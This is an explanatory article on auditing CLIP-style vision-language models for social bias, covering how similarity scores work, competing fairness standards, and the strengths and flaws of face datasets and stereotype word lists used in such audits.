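# Social bias audits of CLIP-style vision-language models and the benchmarks they use

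## CLIP-style models and what a bias audit measures

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method of training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that they produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a sentence that fits it. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in January 2021. Other organisations have since built many more using the same approach, and all of these are called CLIP-style models. Because such a model can compare any phrase with any picture, it can sort photos of food, search an archive for pictures of oak trees, or score how well a stranger's face matches the words "a suspicious person".

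In a social bias audit, the auditor uses the model to score how well photographs of people match loaded phrases or neutral ones, such as "a photo of a doctor", and checks whether the scores differ by race, gender or age.

### From two encoders to one similarity score

The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of 512 to 1,024 numbers in OpenAI's models. The text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. To compare image *i* with text *j*, the model computes $s_{ij}$, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

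Training makes these cosines meaningful. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, fed the encoders batches of 32,768 images with their captions. A batch of *N* pairs allows *N*² pairings, of which only *N* are real. The training objective rewards high similarity for the real pairings and low similarity for the rest:

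$$
L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]
$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to an image's own caption among all captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to a caption's own image among all images in the batch. The loss *L* falls as both probabilities rise. It does not distinguish between what a photograph shows and what people on the web tend to write beside such photographs, so the model can learn social associations from the captions.

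The temperature τ sets how sharply the model turns differences in similarity into differences in probability. CLIP learns τ during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a gap of 0.01 between two cosine similarities multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Tiny differences in similarity can therefore look large when an auditor reports them as probabilities.

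After training, the same similarities are used for zero-shot classification and retrieval. Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples of the task. The user writes each label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and the model picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. The temperature changes the probabilities but not which label is picked. The model can choose only from the labels it is given, so if they are "doctor" and "nurse", it will assign one of them to a portrait of a plumber. In retrieval, the user provides one piece of text, and the model ranks a pool of images by their similarity to it and returns the top *k*.

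### The main models and where people use them

OpenAI published the weights of its CLIP models but not their training data, so outsiders cannot check how often the data pairs, for example, a Black face with a word for crime. Radford and colleagues collected the 400 million image-text pairs by searching the internet for text containing one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. The released checkpoints have names such as ViT-L/14, which means a large vision transformer that divides each image into patches 14 pixels square.

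OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP with the same objective. Its developers trained it on public datasets of image-text pairs that the group LAION gathered from the web. LAION-400M is about the size of OpenAI's dataset, and LAION-2B is roughly five times larger. Google's SigLIP changes the objective by judging separately whether each image and caption match, whereas CLIP compares all the captions in a batch to pick the one that fits an image. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which used a dataset of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. The texts cover 109 languages, though 90% of the training pairs come from English pages. The team also filtered the data to reduce gender imbalances and links between gender and occupation.

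Few people use these models directly, but many use products that contain one. Image search engines rank pictures by such vectors. Dataset builders use CLIP scores to decide which web images to keep. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, passes the user's request through CLIP's text encoder. Multimodal assistants, the chatbots that accept pictures, commonly join a CLIP or SigLIP image encoder to a language model. Researchers also use CLIP as a measurement tool. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), for example, uses CLIP-based measurements to look for race and gender bias in generated video. A bias in the encoder could affect any of these uses, but *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) points out that bias in a model's vectors does not always carry over into the tasks built on them.

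### An audit in miniature

Suppose an auditor has portraits of two women and two men, and two prompts, "a photo of a friendly person" and "a photo of a hostile person". The model returns eight similarity scores, one for each pair of portrait and prompt (the numbers are invented).

| Portrait | "friendly" | "hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 0.252 | 0.241 |
| Woman B | 0.238 | 0.235 |
| Man A | 0.246 | 0.249 |
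| Man B | 0.231 | 0.226 |

Reading along the rows gives a forced-choice test. Man A scores slightly higher for "hostile", so he gets that label, and the other three get "friendly". Half the men and none of the women are labeled "hostile", which looks like a bias against men.

Ranking the portraits by the "friendly" column gives a retrieval test. The top two are Woman A and Man A, so the result is balanced by gender. Man A ranks second for "friendly" even though the forced choice labeled him hostile. With the multiplier at 100, the model puts only 57% on "hostile" for him, compared with 75% on "friendly" for Woman A, but a count of labels treats the two decisions alike.

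An auditor who compares averages gets yet another result, in which the groups differ almost entirely on "friendly." The women's mean similarity to "friendly" is 0.245 and the men's is 0.2385, a gap of 0.0065, while their means for "hostile" differ by only 0.0005.

Four faces are too few to draw conclusions from. Radford and colleagues ran their main probe on 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. A larger sample would not remove the disagreement between the three readings, because each measures something different. It also would not settle who belongs in which group. In most datasets, the race and gender labels record what an annotator perceived, and the person in the photograph may identify differently.

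### Four things called bias

The word "bias" covers several complaints about a model, and a model can deserve one without deserving the others.

Denigration, the crudest of these harms, occurs when the model attaches a degrading label to a person, such as matching a face to "criminal" or "gorilla". Radford and colleagues tested for it by adding seven labels to FairFace's race and gender categories: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this harm "demeaning". They explain that neither the tag "gorilla" nor a photograph of Black people is objectionable alone, but together they repeat a long history of likening Black people to apes. Applying such labels to every group at the same rate would not make them acceptable, so an auditor has reason to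 report how often they occur overall as well as how the rates differ between groups.

A stereotyped association links a group with a trait or role, as when an image tagger applies "nurse" to women who are doctors. The association can be stereotyped even when every tag is correct. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a system that tags men with their professions and women with their appearance, which implies that men matter for their work and women for their looks.

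Unequal representation concerns who appears in a set of search results. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of images of people at work, measures it by searching with captions such as "the doctor and their patient" in a pool where annotators perceived half the doctors as masculine and half as feminine, then counting how many of each appear among the top results. No single image in the results is wrong, so any harm lies in the selection as a whole.

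Unequal accuracy means that a model performs a task better for some groups than for others. VisoGender measures this too, as the difference between how often a model correctly matches "his" to pictured men and "her" to pictured women. Hall and colleagues found that this gap and the retrieval gap can favor opposite genders, so neither can substitute for the other. Closing the accuracy gap also doesn't guarantee that a model is harmless. Radford and colleagues warn that a company might cite good performance on under-represented groups to justify facial recognition, then deploy it in ways that disproportionately harm some of those groups.

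These kinds of harm overlap. A model that matches "beautiful" to fewer photographs of one group both stereotypes and demeans that group. Katzman and colleagues sorted existing ways to measure fairness in image tagging into five types and found that each could measure any of four harms: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing a group, and reifying it (treating a social category as a natural fact). Auditors therefore have to name the harm they mean, because readers cannot infer it from the method. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) adds that these harms are theoretical constructs, which researchers can measure only through things they can observe. Researchers still dispute the definitions, as *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) shows by comparing three earlier taxonomies. Audits of CLIP-style models mostly focus on stereotypes and demeaning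 labels. They also risk reifying groups, since they have to sort faces into fixed races and two genders before comparing groups.

### Equal treatment or real-world frequencies

Whether a difference between groups counts as bias depends on the standard used. Most audits of CLIP-style models use equal treatment, meaning that each group should receive a label, or appear in the results, at the same rate when the prompt is neutral. For labels, this is demographic parity, $P(\text{label}\mid\text{group A})=P(\text{label}\mid\text{group B})$. Under the competing standard, results should match real-world proportions, so if 28% of chief executives are women, 28% of the images retrieved for "chief executive" should show women.

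The two standards do not always conflict. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's image results with the workforce and found that women made up about a tenth of the top 100 pictures for "CEO" but more than a quarter of US chief executives, so the results fail both standards. *An Image of Society* (2021) also compared search results with the workforce, and reported 42% women in the results for a field with 50% women, where the two standards coincide. They conflict when, for example, a search for plumbers returns almost only men, which is accurate if results should match the workforce but heavily biased if they should show women and men equally.

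The case for equal treatment is stronger when a photograph cannot show which label is correct. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) separate objective labels, on which people from different backgrounds would mostly agree, from subjective ones. For a subjective choice, such as between "criminal" and "innocent person", they ask for equal rates across groups. There is no true rate at which faces look criminal, and a group's crime statistics are not evidence about the person in the picture.

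Demographic parity, which requires a model to assign a label at the same rate in each group, can be the wrong criterion for objective labels. If a larger share of women than men in a dataset wear necklaces, a model can equalise the two rates only by missing real necklaces or reporting ones that aren't there. Lee and colleagues describe this weakness in general terms. Ali and colleagues avoid it by comparing only people who wear the item and measuring whether the model detects it equally often in each group.

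Fairness is harder to define for occupations in image search. Hall and colleagues note that a neutral query has no correct ranking, which favours giving each group an equal chance of appearing. Yet they also compare their results with US labour statistics, which can help distinguish a model that mirrors the labour market from one that exaggerates its imbalances. Kay and colleagues found that people rate results higher when they fit the stereotype of a career, and that changing the gender balance of results can shift what people believe about the real proportions. A search engine that reproduces existing gender imbalances may therefore help to preserve them. Katzman and colleagues warn, however, that forcing the same tags onto every group can deny the part that group membership plays in people's lives.

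Anyone who prefers real-world frequencies as the target must also specify which population they come from. US labour statistics, for example, are an odd target for a search made in Lagos. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024) treat the reference population as a choice that depends on the application, and warn that a biased reference passes its bias on to the results.

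"Equal" can mean two things in retrieval: each picture has the same chance of being returned, or each group appears in equal numbers. If a search returns ten pictures from a pool of 80 men and 20 women, equal chances give eight men and two women on average, while equal numbers would require five of each. The two meanings coincide on a balanced pool, so an audit that uses balanced faces doesn't have to choose between them, but someone running a real archive does. Ali and colleagues conclude that no model can satisfy every fairness measure at once and that many papers build in "unexamined value judgments" by picking one. Equal treatment is the sensible default for trait and crime words, but for occupations a careful auditor reports both comparisons.

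### Audits from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's probes in the CLIP paper came first, in early 2021, and used FairFace and photographs of members of the US Congress. In 2022 Berg and colleagues ranked face photographs against prompts such as "clever" and "lazy", which shifted attention from labels to search. VisoGender, the ten-dataset comparison by Ali and colleagues, and work by Wolfe and colleagues on sexual objectification all appeared in 2023. Oesterling and colleagues studied combinations of attributes in 2024, and in 2025 the SigLIP 2 team tested its models with a gender-association measure that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had defined in 2024. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) examines individual neurons in the image encoders of CLIP and multimodal assistants, and *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026)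 traces bias to particular components of one checkpoint. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) tries to correct the model while it is in use. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests larger vision-language models for social bias, and *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (October 2026) tests image encoders that a user can steer with a phrase such as "the man".

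## Choosing face datasets and other photographs of people

An audit needs photographs of people and a record of each person's race, gender or age. Auditors usually reuse public collections, very often FairFace, so they inherit the creators' decisions about whom to include, how to crop the pictures and which demographic categories to use.

### Cropped faces, whole scenes and synthetic people

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) contains 108,501 faces cropped from larger photographs, most of them from Flickr. Cropping removes objects and settings, such as a stethoscope, a kitchen or a gun, that might explain why a picture matches a word. *DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023) criticizes face datasets for this, arguing that any match between a caption and a face alone is "incidental at best". For trait and crime words, cropping is an advantage because no object or setting can seem to justify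 the label. The objection is stronger for occupations, because a search engine ranks photographs of people at work, and a tightly cropped face represents those photographs poorly.

Photographs can also be cropped more or less tightly. Kärkkäinen and Joo released FairFace in two versions, with margins of 0.25 and 1.25 around the face, and the wider one includes more hair, clothing and background. Two audits using FairFace may therefore have used different crops, so auditors should report the margin.

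Seth and colleagues built PATA (Protected Attribute Tag Association) to supply the missing context. It has 4,934 images from search engines and stock-photo libraries, sorted into 24 scenes such as an office, a laboratory and a gym. They give the example of a model that mistakes drinking water for drinking alcohol only when the drinker belongs to a certain group, a bias that only a scene can reveal. But balancing the number of people from each group does not make their pictures otherwise comparable. If more of the men than the women in the "doctor" scene wear stethoscopes, a model that responds only to stethoscopes will look biased against women.

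Two other collections of scenes have more detailed labels. For FACET (2023), a benchmark from Meta, trained annotators from several world regions recorded 13 attributes, including perceived skin tone and age group, and assigned people to 52 classes such as hairdresser and reporter. Because each person has a correct class, FACET is well suited to testing whether a model is more accurate for some groups than for others. PHASE labels the perceived demographics of people in Google's Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned web images that developers have used to train vision-language models. Its pictures therefore resemble the images such models learn from.

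One comparison favoured portraits. In *debiaSAE*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked vision-language models questions about the pictures in several datasets, with and without showing them the pictures. On portrait sets such as UTKFace, the pictures raised scores by 60 to 70 points out of 100. On PATA, the pictures did not improve scores, which suggests that the models could guess the answers from the wording of the questions. This is a serious problem for testing chatbots, but it matters less for CLIP-style models, which cannot score a caption without a picture to compare it with.

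No collection of found photographs can balance everything at once. If younger people smile more in photographs, for instance, a model that responds to smiles will seem to favour the young. Synthetic faces avoid this problem. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic set in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. They named it CausalFace, though other researchers had made it with a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator. Its makers turned each of 100 random faces into six people, a woman and a man of each of three races (Asian, Black and White), all as alike as possible in other respects. They then varied each person's age, smile, lighting and pose, producing 30 pictures per person and 18,000 in all.

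Nine human raters checked each attribute in each CausalFace image. Hausladen and colleagues found that the dataset gave average results similar to those of real photographs on six common measures. They also found small differences in brightness between the race and gender groups, so the images do not fully control for brightness. The generator learned from photographs what changing a person's race looks like, so it may exaggerate the features that people associate with a group.

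Other generators can make whole scenes. In *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to draw the same construction worker or doctor repeatedly, changing only race and gender. The team inspected 1,200 of the images and found 90.8% correct, but 12 of the 100 meant to show Middle Eastern women did not show a woman. An audit using these images would label many of those 12 with the wrong gender. The later SocialCounterfactuals dataset, with the same lead author, extends the method.

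The evaluation is also partly circular, because Howard and colleagues generated the images with Stable Diffusion, which relies on CLIP's text encoder, used CLIP to filter them, and then tested CLIP on them. If CLIP associates "Latino nurse" with a narrow range of appearances, the test images will tend to show the same narrow range.

| Collection | Pictures | Size | Groups recorded | Who assigned them |
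|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Cropped faces, mostly from Flickr | 108,501 | 7 races, 2 genders, 9 age bands | Crowd workers, then a model and the authors |
| UTKFace | Cropped faces from the web and older collections | 23,708 | 5 race groups, 2 genders, age in years | An algorithm, with a human check |
| Chicago Face Database | Studio portraits | About 600 people in the main set | 4 races, 2 genders | The people pictured |
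| PATA | Scenes from search engines and stock libraries | 4,934 | 5 races, 2 genders, 2 age groups | Not stated |
| FACET | Scenes | About 32,000 | Perceived skin tone, gender presentation and age group | Trained annotators |
| PHASE | Captioned web images | About 19,000 | Perceived ethnicity, skin tone, gender and age | Crowd workers |
| CausalFace | Synthetic faces | 18,000 | 3 races, 2 genders, 10 age steps | Generator settings, checked by crowd workers |
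| SocialCounterfactuals | Synthetic scenes | About 171,000 | 6 races, 2 genders, physical traits | The text given to the generator |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Videos | 5,567 people | Age, gender and skin tone, but not race | Participants; annotators for skin tone |
| FHIBE | Photographs taken for the dataset | About 10,300 images of 1,981 people | Ancestry, age, pronouns, skin colour | The people pictured |

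### Strangers assigned FairFace's race labels

Annotators assigned FairFace's seven race categories without asking the people pictured. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), an audit of CLIP and OpenCLIP, incorrectly describes the categories as self-identified. In the version of the FairFace paper published in 2021, Kärkkäinen and Joo explain that they showed each face to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. If at least two agreed on the race, gender or age group, that became the label. If all three differed, the researchers showed the face to three more workers, and discarded the image if those three also disagreed. They then trained a model on the labels, ran it over the whole dataset, and rechecked by hand every image on which the model and the label differed. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field,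 gives the same account.

A FairFace label thus records how crowd workers perceived a face. That is often what an audit needs, since the model also has only the picture, and people are often stereotyped by their looks. But such an audit can only show how a model treats people whom crowd workers took for Latino, for example, not how it treats people who identify as Latino. Discarding the faces the workers disagreed on also makes the groups look more distinct than they are in life.

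Some of the race categories are still hard to tell apart in photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a classifier on FairFace and tested it on new photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests, which crowd workers had also labelled. On average, it agreed with the workers on 93% of White faces and 82% of Black faces, but on only 38% of Southeast Asian faces and 25% of Latino faces. When they merged East and Southeast Asian into one category, agreement on it reached 88%. Some of the disagreement was due to the classifier itself. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newer model fine-tuned on FairFace matched 81% of the dataset's race labels and 96% of its gender labels. An audit's result for "Latino" faces therefore depends on a less clearly defined category than its result for women.

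Kärkkäinen and Joo object to labelling skin tone instead of race because skin tone changes with the lighting, varies widely within groups, and cannot separate East Asian from White faces. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a set of 16,256 annotated images, labels ethnicity because of the lighting problem, citing two photographs in which Barack Obama's skin tone differs because of the light. Race is the better label for studying stereotypes, since people hold stereotypes about groups, while skin tone is more useful for testing whether a model sees dark skin less clearly.

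### FairFace is only roughly balanced

The usual test set is FairFace's validation split, 10,954 images that its creators kept apart from the training images. Al Sahili and colleagues state that each of its 14 combinations of race and gender contains about 782 images. That figure is simply 10,954 divided by 14. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, counted the images in each combination:

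| Race label | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 963 | 1,122 | 2,085 |
| Latino | 830 | 793 | 1,623 |
| Black | 757 | 799 | 1,556 |
| East Asian | 773 | 777 | 1,550 |
| Indian | 763 | 753 | 1,516 |
| Southeast Asian | 680 | 735 | 1,415 |
| Middle Eastern | 396 | 813 | 1,209 |

(Krishnan and colleagues misprint the Southeast Asian total as 1,473; AlDahoul and colleagues give the correct 1,415.)

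There are nearly three times as many White men as Middle Eastern women. How much this imbalance matters depends on the test. In a retrieval test, a model that ranked the faces at random would return about 102 White men and 36 Middle Eastern women among its top 1,000. An auditor who assumed that every combination of race and gender had the same number of faces would expect 71 of each and report a bias that the model does not have.

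A forced-choice test is safer, because the auditor divides by the size of each group, as Al Sahili and colleagues do. But the uneven gender split can still distort the comparison between races. Suppose a model labels 10% of men and 2% of women "criminal", whatever their race. Two thirds of the Middle Eastern faces are men, compared with about half of the Latino ones, so the label rates are 7.4% and 5.9%. The model appears racially biased because it labels Middle Eastern faces "criminal" a quarter more often than Latino ones, but the difference comes entirely from gender. Averaging the rates for men and women within each race removes this error.

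Results for small groups are also noisy. If a model gives a harmful label to 1% of the pictures of Middle Eastern women, that is four pictures, and two more would raise the rate to 1.5%.

Age is far less balanced than race. AlDahoul and colleagues count 5,630 validation images of people aged 20 to 39 and only 439 of people aged 60 or over. A quarter of the validation images show people under 20, so an audit that tests crime words on the whole split tests them on many children. Some combinations of race, gender and age have very few images. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) counts 2,972 White women in their twenties and 22 Middle Eastern women over 70 in the larger training split.

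Kärkkäinen and Joo knew that FairFace was uneven, so they tested commercial gender classifiers on a sample of 7,476 adults with equal numbers from each race, gender and age group. They left out everyone under 20 because the gender of children was often unclear. An auditor who needs to balance only race and gender can draw 396 validation images from each combination of the two, or 5,544 in all. The label files cover fewer images than the headline figure of 108,501. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairFace* lists 86,744 training and 10,954 validation images, a total of 97,698.

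Equal numbers would not make the groups' photographs alike either. To build FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo started with 7,125 random faces, estimated the racial make-up of each country's photographs, and used the estimates to decide how many to sample from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped adding photographs from the United States and Europe. Race in FairFace therefore partly coincides with where the photograph was taken, and perhaps with the light, the camera and the background.

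### Problems in UTKFace and PATA

UTKFace is older and smaller, and some of its faces came from web searches. Kärkkäinen and Joo criticise its use of search terms such as "Asian boy", which may return celebrities or stereotypical faces ahead of ordinary people. They had an interest in criticising it because they were presenting a rival dataset, but they also measured the distances between faces and found that many of UTKFace's were very similar to one another. The use of web searches is a weakness in a test for stereotypes, because the search results may themselves have been stereotyped. UTKFace does record age in single years, so auditors can choose their own age bands.

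PATA's published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports 4,934 images, with 100 to 400 per scene, but the scene counts in its appendix range from 21 for "gun" to 67 for "computer" and add up to only 834. The appendix also gives 834 as the number of images of Indian people, so the most likely explanation is that the scene table covers only that group by mistake. The gender and age counts do add up to 4,934, but the race counts add up to 4,872, which is 62 short. These discrepancies don't invalidate results obtained with PATA, but an auditor should count the files rather than copy the table, especially before reporting results for a single scene.

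Seth and colleagues write that they curated PATA's images by hand to make the distribution even and the categories accurate. They do not say who judged each person's race or how often the judges agreed, so PATA's labels are harder to assess than FairFace's.

### Consent and licences

Few of the people in these pictures agreed to help test AI systems. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, which introduces Sony's FHIBE, compares it with 27 datasets that researchers have used to evaluate fairness. Most were scraped from the internet, and their creators have since withdrawn seven of them. Only four mention consent. Two of these, the Chicago Face Database and Meta's Casual Conversations v2, lack a detailed explanation of how consent was obtained. A third, Dollar Street, has one, but AI development was not a stated purpose of the collection.

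Sony recruited people for FHIBE so that developers could test AI systems on their pictures, and asked them to describe themselves. It is the strongest of the collections here on consent and labels. But its 1,981 people are too few to fill narrow combinations of ancestry, gender and age, which FairFace's tens of thousands of faces sometimes can. It also records ancestry where earlier audits used race, so its results are not directly comparable with theirs. For now, it makes sense to use FairFace for comparison with earlier work and a consent-based set as a check.

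A licence gives the photographer's permission, not the consent of the person photographed, who may not know that the picture is in a dataset. Kärkkäinen and Joo took only Flickr photographs whose Creative Commons licences allow adaptation and commercial use, and their repository gives the dataset's licence as CC BY 4.0, which allows both. Al Sahili and colleagues mistakenly list it as CC BY-NC, which does not allow commercial use. This error could deter a company from using the dataset to audit its own product.

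### When studies use different race categories

FairFace has seven race categories because its creators started with those of the US census, treated Latino as a race, split up the Asian group and added Middle Eastern. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few pictures of them. PATA uses Black, Caucasian, East Asian, Indian and Latino/Hispanic. UTKFace has White, Black, Asian, Indian and a category for everyone else. CausalFace has only Asian, Black and White.

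A study may therefore be unable to check an earlier finding because its dataset lacks the relevant category. Tests on PATA cannot confirm a result about Middle Eastern or Southeast Asian faces, and tests on CausalFace cannot confirm one about Latino or Indian faces either. The same label can also cover different groups in different datasets. "Asian" in UTKFace includes both East and Southeast Asian faces, which FairFace labels separately.

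Researchers usually respond by merging categories. Kärkkäinen and Joo reduced their seven races to four to compare FairFace with UTKFace, while Hausladen and colleagues kept only adults in the three races of CausalFace, which cut FairFace to 38,744 images and UTKFace to 14,630. Merging makes the comparison possible but can hide the disparities an audit is meant to find. For example, a model might label 12% of Southeast Asian faces, 4% of East Asian faces and 8% of White faces "suspicious". With the group sizes in FairFace's validation split, the merged Asian rate would be 7.8%, and the model would seem to treat Asian and White people alike.

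Sorting faces into only two categories, White and non-White, loses even more information. Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier agreed with crowd workers on 64% of non-White faces overall, but on 82% of Black faces and only 25% of Latino faces.

The number of categories also affects the score. Seven races make 21 pairs to compare, five make ten and three make three. The largest gap among 21 pairs will tend to exceed the largest among three by chance, even if the model treats everyone the same. So a higher worst-case score on FairFace than on CausalFace is weak evidence that real photographs reveal more bias.

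Age bands cause a similar problem. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of health professions that used FairFace for its balance, merges the dataset's nine age bands into three and counts everyone aged 50 or over as old. Seth and colleagues use four bands and start their "senior" group at 60, so a 55-year-old counts as old in the first study but middle-aged in the second.

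An auditor can merge fine categories later, but splitting coarse ones requires labelling the images again. When reporting merged figures, it is therefore best to also publish the results and image counts for every original category, so that other researchers can regroup the results to match their own categories.

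## Choosing label sets and stereotype suites

After choosing the photographs, the auditor needs text to compare them with. Some auditors write a few labels themselves. Others use a stereotype suite, a published collection of words, captions or image-text pairs built to reveal stereotyped associations. An audit can detect only the stereotypes that its text covers. Without crime words, for example, it cannot detect a link between race and crime.

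### OpenAI's insulting labels

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) says that OpenAI chose the seven animal and crime labels in its denigration probe for their high potential to degrade people. The other 14 labels name each combination of FairFace's seven races and two genders. For each face, the model has to pick one of the 21 labels.

How often a model assigns insulting labels depends partly on the other labels in the set. In a smaller CLIP model, Hausladen and colleagues found that "a photo of a person" matched 54% of White FairFace faces better than a prompt that named their race, compared with about 4% of Black and Asian faces. If the label "White" fits White faces just as loosely in the model that OpenAI tested, crime labels could outscore it more easily, and White faces could receive more crime labels even if the model does not associate them with crime in particular.

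A missing label can distort the result too. The original set had no label for children, and the model gave 29.5% of faces aged 10 to 19 an animal or crime label. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child", the rate fell to 14.7%, while the rate for people in their sixties barely changed. The seven labels also have no favourable counterparts, such as "innocent person", so the probe cannot show whether a model scores crime words above favourable descriptions of the same face.

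Agarwal and colleagues used two longer lists for photographs of members of Congress. One contained 300 occupations, and the other combined all the labels that image taggers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. The second list resembles the output of a real tagging product, but it may carry over the taggers' biases. If the taggers labeled women's hair more often than men's, the list will contain more words that fit women's hair.

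### Longer lists written by researchers

So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy) is much broader. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this set of 374 words in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. They took four categories from a report on how US federal agencies use AI, picking areas where software that analyses faces could harm marginalised groups: criminal justice, education and wealth, healthcare, and occupation. They added appearance, behaviour, portrayal in the media, politics and religion because a model might treat such words as stand-ins for race or gender.

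The team filled the categories with words picked by hand from earlier research on language models and image captioning. They then asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, for more and kept about 40% of its suggestions. They do not say how much of the final list came from GPT-3.5. A language model can quickly supply stereotypes that people often write down, but it may miss those that seldom appear in English text.

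Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their choices lean towards the West. The political words include "democrat", "republican" and "anti-american", the healthcare words include "uninsured", and no word refers to caste. An auditor testing a product for India would need to add to the list.

Each word goes into a simple template, such as "a photo of a bossy person" or "a photo of a homemaker". The team compared each prompt with the faces in FairFace's training split and examined the 100 best matches. Testing so many words can reveal associations that nobody thought to look for, such as one between "homemaker" and Indian women. But with 374 words and 14 combinations of race and gender, an auditor makes 5,236 comparisons, and some of the top-100 counts will look lopsided by chance.

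Reporting only the top word in each category can also mislead. In one OpenCLIP model, the political word most associated with Black faces was "populist", but its score was −0.07, meaning it matched Black faces slightly less well than other faces. It ranked first only because the other political words scored even lower.

The published description of So-B-IT is also inconsistent. The abstract mentions ten categories, but the text and the printed list have nine. The list contains about 400 words, more than 160 of them occupations. The results include a tenth category, "stereotyping", and words missing from the printed list, such as "oriental", "migrant" and "redneck". Two audits could therefore both use So-B-IT but test different words, so each should publish the list it used.

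Seth and colleagues wrote PATA's 78 positive and 88 negative captions to fit the scenes in its photographs, considering which descriptions might offend people of a particular race, gender or age in each scene. For people at a computer, the race test includes "Photo of a software professional" and "Photo of a cyber-criminal". Both captions suit the setting, so the presence of a computer should not by itself favor either one.

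The line between positive and negative captions is not always clear. In the gender test, "Photo of an office secretary" counts as negative for the computer scene and "Photo of an actor" counts as negative for the laboratory, though neither is an insult. Seth and colleagues may have included them because they give a woman a different role from the one the scene suggests, which would make them stereotypes. "Cyber-criminal", however, is a degrading label for anyone, and an average over all the negative captions mixes the two kinds. Seth and colleagues do not report asking members of the groups whether the captions offended them. Each combination of scene and attribute also has only about one positive and one negative caption, so a result for a single scene may depend on the wording of one sentence.

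### Words from psychology

Hausladen and colleagues criticise earlier audits for choosing their words ad hoc. They took their own from research on how people judge one another. One source was the ABC model, which describes stereotypes about groups along the dimensions of agency (roughly status or competence), beliefs and communion (roughly warmth).

| Dimension | Positive words | Negative words |
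|---|---|---|
| Communion | trustworthy, sincere, friendly, benevolent, likable, altruistic | untrustworthy, dishonest, unfriendly, threatening, unpleasant, egoistic |
| Agency | powerful, high-status, dominating, wealthy, confident, competitive | powerless, low-status, dominated, poor, meek, passive |

The beliefs dimension runs from progressive words, such as "modern", to conservative ones, such as "traditional". Keeping the dimensions separate matters because stereotypes often combine positive and negative traits. If a model associates older people with both kindness and weakness, a single scale from good to bad could show no bias.

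Hausladen and colleagues also used the older stereotype content model, which has separate word lists for warmth and competence, to check whether their findings held under a second theory. The check is only partly independent, because four of the six warmth words ("trustworthy", "friendly", "sincere" and "likeable") are also on the positive communion list. Competence and positive agency share only "confident", so agreement between those two is better evidence that the findings hold.

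Psychologists validated these words on people, but CLIP may represent them differently. Hausladen and colleagues compared the words' vectors and found that positive words were not significantly closer to one another than to their negative counterparts. A face that matches "friendly" well may therefore match "unfriendly" well too.

However, the words do carry some of their ordinary meaning. As synthetic faces went from a frown to a smile, their match scores for positive and negative agency words moved in almost exactly opposite directions (a correlation of −0.99). The correlation for communion words was weaker (−0.54) and could be due to chance. An auditor should measure both ends of each dimension, because a high score for "friendly" does not imply a low one for "unfriendly".

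Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words measure more broadly whether a model associates a group with good or bad things. They come from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups or objects with pleasant and unpleasant words. *Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023) used 60 positive and 60 negative words, many from the original research on that test. The NRC-VAD lexicon, which Saif Mohammad compiled at Canada's National Research Council, is a much larger source. It contains ratings of about 20,000 English words for valence (pleasantness), arousal and dominance, based on crowd workers' judgments. An auditor can take words from both ends of the valence scale.

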